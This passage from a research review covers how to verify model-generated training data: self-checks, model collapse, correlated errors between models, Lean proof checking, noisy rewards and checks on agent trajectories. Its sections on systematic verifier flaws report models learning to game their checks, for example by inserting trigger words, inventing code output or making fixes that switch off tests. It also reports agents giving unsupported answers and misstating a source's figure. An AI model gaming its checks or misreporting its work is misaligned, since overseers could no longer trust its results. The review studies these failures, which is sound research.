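| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
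| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model lost a large part of its ability under every rule. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification. The decline without review supports their worry about unchecked code, but the differences between checks fit their conclusion poorly. On HumanEval+, three of the four models finished with better results under the good-or-bad self-check than under either external check. On MBPP+, two of the four finished best with no review.

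These differences are also small and uncertain. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's scores of 12.2% with the self-check and 9.8% with the compile check differ by about four problems. The reported runs used a single random seed, and scores jumped between rounds. For example, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score under the good-or-bad check rose from 6.1% in the fourth round to 10.4% in the fifth. The self-checks also had an advantage because they picked the best quarter of a large pool, while the compile check rejected only about one program in ten in Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round.

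Compiling is a weak test of correctness. It catches syntax errors, but a program that treats 2100 as a leap year still compiles. Running the programs revealed many problems that the compile check missed. In a sample of 500 programs written by a model after ten rounds with this check, 11.4% ran without an error. Most of the rest stopped because a software library was missing, which Song and colleagues did not count as a failure. None of the five main rules tested whether a program did the task in its prompt, so the study can't show how well an external check of correctness would have worked.

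The test also cannot show how much of the decline came from mistakes in the code, because it includes no comparison model trained in the same way on correct programs. In another test, Song and colleagues replaced 5% of each round's programs with fresh, verified ones, but the final score did not improve. In mathematical analyses of simpler models, by contrast, even one outside example per round can prevent collapse.

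Their theorem concerns an extreme case. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c* for a given prompt, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the check accepts it. Among the accepted programs, the share of *c* is

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*c*′) *r*(*c*′)

where the sum runs over all programs the model might write. If the check accepts every program with the same probability *r*, the sum equals *r*, the two cancel, and *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*). Accepting 90% of everything only discards a random tenth of the programs, so the training data have the same mixture of right and wrong code as they would without a check.

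The algebra is right, but it also applies to external checks. A compile check no longer filters anything out once every program compiles. Song and colleagues argue that self-checks tend to reach this state because a model comes to approve of its own style as it deteriorates. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the good-or-bad check always kept exactly 25% of the programs. A judge can also become more likely to reject outputs. Li and colleagues' judge came to reject nearly everything when it was trained on its own verdicts.

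### When checking is easier than answering

The best argument for self-checks is that many answers are easier to check than to find. For example, most people need a while to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once, but anyone can confirm in three steps that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. Researchers call this the *generation-verification gap*. According to Shafayat and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper by a different Song and co-authors, formalised the gap and treated it as central to whether a model can improve itself.

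The gap matters for training if the answers a model approves are right more often than its answers overall. Whether a gap exists depends on the task. Checking a combination of numbers by adding them up is easier than searching for the right combination. But a model that is wrong about the courier's Sunday deliveries needs the same missing fact to check its answer as to answer correctly.

He and colleagues tested self-checking on number puzzles like this one. The model wrote a solution, judged whether it reached the target, and was rewarded according to that verdict. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judge, but they recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions went from solving over 60% of the puzzles to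 over 80%. The base version, without that training, succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt.

Models need training to judge harder material. Before training, the three models that Pan and colleagues tested correctly judged their own solutions to a standard set of maths problems only 54% to 57% of the time. *CoVerRL* trains one model to both generate and judge solutions. It treats the majority answer as an example of a correct solution and the rarest answer as an example of an incorrect one. When the judge rejects the majority answer, the system drops the question from training.

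For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, verdict accuracy rose from 55.8% to 81.2%, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% instead of stalling. The model averaged 36.9% on first attempts, compared with 33.1% for TTRL. Training used no outside answers, so the judge must have found some errors in the majority answers using information already in the model.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, applied stricter self-checks before a single round of fine-tuning. Their model wrote eight solutions to each of tens of thousands of questions, and each solution had to pass three checks:

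- *Cycle consistency.* The model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
- *Facts and logic.* The model looks for false statements and bad reasoning.
- *Correctness.* The model judges whether the solution is right.

The model repeated each check five times, and a single rejection removed the solution. The table gives Qwen3-4B's scores on two mathematics competitions.

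| | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Trained on solutions that passed a simple right-or-wrong question | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained on solutions that passed all three checks | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Not trained, but using all three checks during the test | 68.0% | 45.3% |

The full method raised scores by an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The 16.7 points in the paper's abstract are the sum of the two mathematics gains. Checking during the test took up to 168 model calls per problem, while the trained model needed one. Filtering was essential for code, where training on all the solutions made Qwen3-4B worse. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B also improved on average, though less in mathematics, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.9 points on one science test.

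Repeating a check removes only the judge's random mistakes. If a judge approves a wrong solution 30% of the time, independently on each try, the solution passes all five of five tries only 0.2% of the time. But if the solution gets leap years wrong and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge will approve it every time. Lee and Liang acknowledge that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes. They also tested only one round, and with majority voting the damage often came after the first round.

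In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) instead used outside information to train the judge. One copy of a model sees a problem, a flawed attempt and a correct reference solution, so it can find the flaw by comparing the two. A second copy, the judge, sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to give the same feedback. After training, the judge no longer needs reference solutions.

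They then had Qwen3-8B solve difficult problems in up to 20 rounds, revising its solution whenever the judge rejected it. On science problems that the model had failed in every earlier attempt, it scored 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with an untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one. The untrained judge's verdicts became more favourable from round to round although the solutions did not improve, so a system that trained on whatever this judge approved would accumulate mistakes in its training data.

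The judge also helped Wu and Raghunathan train the generator. They took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its solutions in response to the judge's feedback. Its accuracy on first attempts at hard maths problems, with no judge present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Further ordinary training produced no gain. But the generator's reward always came from the true answers, and the judge had learned from reference solutions. The work shows how an external source can improve a model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the model could have improved without one. The method is still useful to a company because it needs reference solutions only for the training problems and can use the judge on others.

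### Whether another model is an independent judge

Using a different model as the judge keeps the verdicts from drifting with the generator, as long as the company doesn't retrain both together. It helps with systematic errors only if the two models make different ones. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of a Llama and a Qwen model, which is encouraging, but other measurements are less so.

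*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose outcomes the models might already have seen in training made no real difference.

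Such a high correlation leaves little for a second or third opinion to add. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

Consulting three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only 15%. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%, and three independent forecasters by 67%. The problem may be smaller for tasks such as coding, because in forecasting a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprising events affect human forecasters too, and their errors are much less correlated.

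*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). If the models had made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every question, each would have had to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many shared errors. Part of the overlap occurs because some questions are harder than others, but a panel of these four models would still have been unanimous and wrong on all 172. The subject is narrow, and two wrong models always agree on a yes-or-no question, so the figure is weak evidence about open-ended work.

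*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It finds more agreement between models that share a developer or underlying design, and between models that are individually more accurate. The link with accuracy may be partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models choose those more often. Even so, a developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may match the generator's.

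All these studies compare the answers models give, but judging answers is a different task. A model might recognise a mistake in someone else's program that it would have made itself, or approve a mistake it would never have made. A company choosing a judge would have to measure how often each candidate approves the generator's wrong answers, using tasks with known results.

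## How accurate must a check be before its data are fit for training?

How accurate a check must be depends on how often the generator is right. A check that rejects nine wrong outputs in ten can produce a mostly correct training set from easy tasks and a mostly wrong one from hard tasks. Only a check that almost never accepts a wrong output avoids this problem, and proof checkers come closest.

### Proof checkers

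Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates it with the theorem that if *a* = *b* then *b* = *a*. The writer states the theorem and gives *tactics*, commands that reduce what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Lean turns these commands into a full formal proof, and a trusted core program, the *kernel*, checks it. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive it looks, so a system can write many attempts and learn from the ones that pass.

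*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter language model reasons about a formal statement and writes a whole proof, and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof. The model makes 24 attempts at each statement. One version trained on about 3,800 statements and another on about 1,700. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several similar provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. It also describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which can keep training on the problem it is trying to solve.

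The same loop can use a weaker check. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, then trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. Sheen and Zhou count STaR among the methods that filter by the final answer. This filter can accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will pass about half the time.

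Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what someone meant. If the online shop wants a proof that its delivery dates are right, someone might write the formal requirement that every delivery date falls after the order date. A program that wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year could meet this requirement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof even though some delivery dates could be wrong.

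*Checking the Checkers* reports that an audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. It also describes a system that automatically translates ordinary maths answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers this system accepted were right, but it was still useful for training. When it confirmed majority answers during reinforcement learning, one model averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when it trained on the true answers.

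### Why hard tasks need stricter checks

Most checks accept some wrong outputs. Suppose the shop's coding agent attempts 1,000 routine bug reports and gets half of them right, then attempts 1,000 difficult ones and gets 5% right. A test suite accepts 90% of the working fixes and 10% of the broken ones. From the routine reports, it accepts 450 working fixes and 50 broken ones, so 90% of the accepted fixes work. From the difficult reports, it accepts 45 working fixes and 95 broken ones, so only 32% work.

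The share of accepted outputs that are right is the *purity* of the data. Let *a* be the share of the generator's outputs that are right, *t* the share of right outputs that the check accepts, and *f* the *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Then

purity = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The table shows purity for a check that accepts 90% of right outputs.

| Share of outputs that are right | *f* = 10% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.25% |
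|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 95% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 78% |

To reach 95% purity on the difficult reports, the test suite can accept only about one in every 400 broken fixes. Accepting more of the working fixes hardly helps. If the suite accepted all the working fixes but still accepted 10% of the broken ones, purity would rise only from 32% to 34%.

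The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the check multiplies the odds that an output is right by *t*/*f*. For this test suite, *t*/*f* is 9, so passing it raises the odds on the difficult reports from 1:19 to 9:19. A second check with the same rates would multiply them by nine again and raise purity to 81%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Different models share many errors, so a second model's approval usually raises the odds by less than this.

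*Checking the Checkers* reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so its *t*/*f* was about 2.5. At the language model's rates, purity would be 71% for a generator that is right half the time and 12% for one that is right 5% of the time.

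Checking can improve a batch even if its purity stays low. It raised the share of difficult fixes that worked from 5% to 32%, and purity exceeds *a* whenever *t* is greater than *f*. A model that copied the accepted fixes perfectly would be better than its generator, though much worse than a model trained only on working fixes. If the test suite's mistakes were random, repeating the cycle would raise the share of working fixes to 81% and then 97%. Whether a batch is fit for training therefore depends on what else the developer could use and whether the check's mistakes are random.

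### A threshold at one half

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a precise threshold for a simplified case. Training on the accepted data succeeds if

generator's error rate < 1 / (1 + *f*/*t*)

The error rate is 1 − *a*, and rearranging gives (1 − *a*)*f* < *at*. The accepted data must contain more right outputs than wrong ones, that is, have a purity above one half. Without a check, *t* equals *f*, and the generator must be right more than half the time. With the shop's test suite, it can be wrong up to 90% of the time. On the difficult bug reports it is wrong 95% of the time, which is over the limit.

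The proof assumes that:

- Every question has two possible labels, and both are equally common.
- The inputs for each label form a bell-shaped cluster, or a distribution with similar properties, and the new model separates the labels with a straight boundary.
- The check decides on each example independently, with the same *t* and *f* for both labels.
- The supply of synthetic data is unlimited.

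Under these assumptions, the new model either matches the best possible classifier or gets every label backwards. With limited data, the results are less extreme. In one set of simulations, a weak verifier worked best with about 10,000 accepted examples, and adding more made the results worse. Similarly, Generator B's voting learner did best with eleven examples of each kind.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this analysis treats the generator's errors as random label noise. Purity has to exceed one half on each kind of question separately when errors are systematic, as Generator B's are, but a purity below one half can be enough when errors are scattered among many alternatives.

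Feng and colleagues tested their threshold on a task with exact answers. They trained small transformers to calculate *eigenvalues*, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for random 5 × 5 matrices. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. The first model, the generator, learned from 200,000 correct examples and got 20.2% of new cases right. They then trained new models from scratch on the generator's answers for up to 10 million more matrices. Even 10 million unchecked examples left the new model worse than its generator, but accuracy nearly doubled with an exact check.

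This filtering could not have relied on the generator's own confidence. When the generator produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it ranked as most likely was right for only 19.2%.

The researchers also tried weaker checks, which accepted every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model matched its generator when 1/(1 + *f*/*t*) was about 0.65, which means the check accepted about 54% of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues call 0.65 close to the generator's error rate, as their theorem predicts. But the generator was right only 20.2% of the time, so its error rate was about 80%. At the break-even point, only about a third of the accepted answers were right, a lower share than the theorem requires for the data to be useful. Near misses may explain this, since 66.9% of the generator's answers were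 within 2% of the truth. Matching the generator is also an easier goal than the perfect accuracy in the theorem.

A second experiment used news summaries, and there a stronger model was not a better selector. The generator, Llama-2-7B, learned from an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then summarised the whole collection. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

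- the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones
- the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama-3 model found most predictable
- the summaries that the generator itself found most predictable

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama-2, but its selection was about as useful for training as a random one. Llama-2's own selection worked better, and the model trained on it outscored Llama-2. The measured values of 1/(1 + *f*/*t*), adapted to a graded score, matched this order. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's preferences were less related to the quality of Llama-2's summaries.

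The experiment used Llama-3 only for predictability scores, not to judge whether summaries were accurate, so it is weak evidence about stronger models as judges. Comparison with professional summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth by this measure beat training on every professional summary in the collection. But a developer with unchecked outputs usually has no such references.

### Random mistakes in rewards

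Reinforcement learning tolerates more false passes than imitation does, because it compares attempts with one another. A right attempt earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one *f*, while the average over all attempts is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting this baseline gives the average push on each kind of attempt:

right attempts: (1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*)

wrong attempts: −*a*(*t* − *f*)

On the difficult bug reports, that is +0.76 for a working fix and −0.04 for a broken one, even though most of the fixes that pass are broken. The direction depends only on whether *t* is greater than *f*.

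Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over many steps. In their simplest model, the share of right outputs changes at a rate proportional to

(*t* − *f*)/σ × [*a*(1 − *a*)]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *t* is greater than *f*, wrong outputs eventually disappear, as long as the model is right at least occasionally. If *t* is smaller, right outputs disappear. Noise changes the speed but not the final result. Hard tasks are slow for another reason, the squared term. By this formula, the agent would at first learn about 19 times more slowly from the difficult bug reports than from the routine ones.

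Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while changing some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | *t* − *f* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
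| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. The claim that noise affects only the speed remains untested, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. At the same value of *t* − *f*, false passes did somewhat more harm than false rejections.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and, for some groups of attempts at the same problem, reversed every test result. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results, although a loss of 2.9 points is within the uncertainty. Reversing a whole group reverses the direction of its training updates, so correct groups outweigh reversed ones as long as fewer than half are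 reversed.

The paper's title is broader than its results. Plesner and colleagues chose the reversals afresh each time, so their verifier did not keep making the same errors. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model, each in a single run.

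### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever an output has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature. Suppose the shop's test suite rejects a tenth of working fixes at random but always accepts a broken fix that switches off one of the tests. Because the broken fix passes more often, each round of filtering makes it about 11% more common relative to the working fixes, so it eventually outnumbers them, however rare it was at first.

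Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such mistakes by adding flaws to an exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, and systematic false rejections had similar effects. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

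Systematic false passes did lasting damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, final accuracy was 85.6% without the flaw. It was 64.3% with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to valid arithmetic, and its progress stalled because every answer now passed. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output, so training reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers.

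Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the result depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were usually better or worse than the model's other answers. When those answers were usually worse, common phrases caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before they did any harm.

The false-pass rate at the start of training poorly predicted how well the trained models would do. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models did worse. A plausible reason is that they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using the exact verifier on every tenth step fixed most of the stalled runs, but preventing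 collapse required using it on every second step.

Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has deliberately altered. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a standard opening, and a model trained on its verdicts began 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:". A verifier can also become less accurate as the generator improves. In another study the review covers, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. The rates a developer measures before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

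The reward can't reveal this kind of failure, because it rises whether or not the failure occurs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect which accepted outputs are wrong, and that it can't guarantee fewer wrong outputs without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct responses.

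### Filtering round after round

Repeated filtering moves a model's estimates toward the verifier's, even if the verifier is wrong. Suppose deliveries take five days on average, the generator estimates six, and the verifier estimates four and a half and accepts only examples close to that. As the generator retrains on the accepted examples, its estimate falls from six days to five and then to four and a half. Its error shrinks from one day to zero and then grows to half a day. If the verifier's estimate were three and a half days, the final error would be a day and a half, which is larger than the original error.

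Yi and colleagues prove for linear regression that the model converges to the verifier's belief. Apart from sampling noise, its distance from that belief shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that a verifier is unbiased.

Their experiments with image generation fit this account. A generator of handwritten digits started with 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's quality improved quickly and then levelled off. Its final distance from real images, on a standard measure, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or worse images.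 Without a verifier, quality declined severely.

An unbiased verifier does better. Sheen and Zhou prove that if it is strict enough relative to the noise in the generated examples, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round. However, they also find that stricter checking can increase error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computing power. In the case where noise exceeds the generator's own error, two parts of the new model's error are proportional to

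δσ/*m* and σ(*d* − *s*)/(*mn*δ)

Here δ is the largest error the verifier accepts, σ is the noise, *m* is the number of generated examples and *n* the number of original ones. The model has *d* parameters, of which training updates *s* and freezes the rest. A smaller δ reduces the first part by making the accepted examples more accurate. It also leaves fewer examples, so errors in the frozen parameters have a larger effect and the second part increases. The two parts balance when δ is around √((*d* − *s*)/*n*), and stricter checking increases their sum. When training updates every parameter, the second part disappears.

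### What filtering leaves out

Even a perfect check changes the mixture of tasks in the data. Suppose the shop's agent attempts 1,000 common bugs and fixes 90% of them, then attempts 1,000 rare bugs and fixes 5%. A perfect check accepts 900 fixes for common bugs and 50 for rare ones. Rare bugs therefore fall from half of the attempts to about 5% of the training data, although they are the work a model trained on that data most needs to learn.

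An imperfect check can also leave the accepted data much less pure for rare bugs than for common ones. The test suite with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 would accept 820 fixes for common bugs, of which 810 work, and 140 for rare bugs, of which 45 work. Overall purity is 89%, but only 32% of the accepted fixes for rare bugs work.

Checkers also reject some kinds of right answers more often than others. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. They accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average on maths problems, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of those differed from the reference only in language, formatting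 or notation. Training on what such a checker accepts can therefore teach a model to avoid valid but unusual answers.

Similarly, Yi and colleagues attribute part of the final plateau in the digit experiment to a verifier that rejected too many of the harder-to-generate images. They had already selected the best tenth of the images for each digit separately to keep the easiest digits from dominating the data.

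A company could use the same kind of quota for bugs. At a success rate of 5%, collecting 900 working fixes for rare bugs takes about 18,000 attempts, which may be worthwhile if the check is nearly exact. But with the 90/10 test suite, about 1,700 broken fixes would also pass, and purity would still be 32%.

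## Why is the work of agents on long tasks hard to check?

The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which a program can compare with the right one. An agent's work on a long task is harder to check because its trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and the final result often doesn't show which of them were sound. A model that imitates the trajectory learns the steps as well as the result, so checking the result covers only part of what the model will copy.

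### How mistakes add up

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 1,000-step task, the chance is below 0.01%.

This formula treats the first mistake as final, but agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If the online shop's agent edits the wrong file, the delivery date will still be wrong when it runs the program, and it can look elsewhere. Let ε be the chance that an agent on the right track leaves it at any step, and ρ the chance that an agent off the track gets back. After *n* steps, the agent is on the right track with probability

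ρ/(ε + ρ) + ε/(ε + ρ) × (1 − ε − ρ)^*n*

The table shows this probability when ε is 1%.

| Chance of recovery at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

An agent that recovers easily does about as well on a long task as on a short one. But assuming a fixed chance of recovery is also a simplification, because an agent's next step depends on everything in its trajectory so far. A mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*.

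In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two coding agents with the stronger model they had learned to imitate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the trajectories turn by turn on ten bug-fixing problems. The difference between the students and their teacher rose sharply between about the tenth and thirtieth turns and kept growing after that. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that even without an outright mistake, a student can reach situations its teacher never encountered, just by taking a different approach.

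A teacher that solves every problem cleanly gives few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues therefore had the student start each task and the teacher take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it. They kept the trajectories whose final code passed all the tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's steps. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these mixed trajectories and 2,000 ordinary ones from the teacher solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.0% when trained on 3,000 ordinary ones.

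### Right results from bad steps

All of those trajectories had passed their tests, but some of their steps were still harmful to learn from. The table shows the results of Lauffer and colleagues leaving in more of these harmful steps.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the student's earlier training | 31.2% |
| Teacher's steps, without repetitive trajectories | 40.0% |
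| Teacher's steps, with repetitive trajectories | 36.4% |
| Teacher's and student's steps, without repetitive trajectories | 31.8% |

A trajectory counted as repetitive if the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. The agent still solved some of these problems because they were easy. Fewer than 4% of the mixed trajectories were repetitive, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points, or 18 of the 500 problems. A few repetitive trajectories can have a large effect because each loop supplies many nearly identical examples of one step.

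Training on the student's own steps removed almost all of the gain. A 7-billion-parameter student, tested on a different set of problems, was unaffected by training on its own steps, but training on repetitive trajectories lowered its score from 13.3% to 11%.

An agent can also name the right answer without having established it. In an example from Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, because a table of exchange rates is a day out of date. The agent has to find the faulty table. The researchers planted the fault, so they know the answer and the path of objects that connects it to the wrong figure. They measure how much of that path the agent inspected:

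evidence recall = objects on the path that the agent inspected / all objects on the path

The path in this example has three objects. An agent that inspects only one of them before naming the right table has a recall of 1/3. *DataTrace* counts a right answer as unsupported if the agent's recall is below one half.

Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average, but 18% of their right answers were unsupported, ranging from 14.8% to 23.1% between models. All 75 unsupported answers came from problems with an explicit failure, such as an error message, which could reveal the cause. The 105 right answers to problems without an explicit failure were all supported. Some agents may have had good reasons for their unsupported answers, because it can be sensible to take the cause from a reliable error message, and only one path counts as support for each problem. The 18% is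 therefore better evidence of shortcuts than of blind guessing.

Kwok and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on about 500 other cases.

| Training | Right answers | Share of right answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuning on reference paths | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded evidence | 36.7% | 5.4% |

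They think fine-tuning did poorly because an answer looks the same whether or not the agent has evidence for it. The comparison is weaker support for rewarding evidence, because it includes no model trained by reinforcement learning on right answers alone. In a related experiment, a stronger model's unsupported share fell only from 13.3% to 13.0%.

### Useful steps in failed attempts

A check of the result can also discard good work. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular face wash, and the agent finds the right product but reaches a login page and has no password. The user gets nothing, although every step was sensible. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore give each trajectory two verdicts, one on whether the user got what they asked for and one on how well the agent carried out the steps within its control.

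On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, a verifier judged that GPT-5 carried out the steps well in 63.5% of attempts but achieved the goal in only 39.9%. At least 23% of attempts were well executed but unsuccessful, and a filter based on results would have rejected them all. But steps are harder to judge than results. Human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.57 on results and 0.45 on steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

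Another way to use a failed attempt is to change the task to match what the agent did. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, generated training data for agents that operate desktop programs. If an agent was told to set the font size to 20 but chose 19, their system could change the instruction to 19, making the attempt a success at a different task. This works when the new task is also worth learning. It would not help with the February bug, because the shop needs the right dates.

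The system also removed individual steps that didn't fit the task or didn't match what happened on the screen, such as misclicks. This raised the trained agents' success rates by 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points for three models. Judging by the scores, the test had about 214 tasks, so the models completed only three, two and one more tasks, respectively.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Web tasks rarely come with a test suite, so developers often ask a language model to judge the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues compared three such verifiers on attempts by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. In-house experts had labelled 140 of the attempts and outside annotators another 106. The purity figures in the table follow from the reported error rates.

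| Attempts | Verifier | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 70% |
| In-house | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 81% |
| In-house | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| Outside | WebVoyager's judge | 60% | 12% | 23% |
| Outside | WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 31% |
| Outside | Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 64% |

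The team's own design, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria before it sees the attempt, because a model that writes criteria while looking at the attempt tends to choose ones that the agent has met. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and compares them with the agent's claims. In one case, it found that an agent had reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper whose summary gave 2.8%. Checking a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

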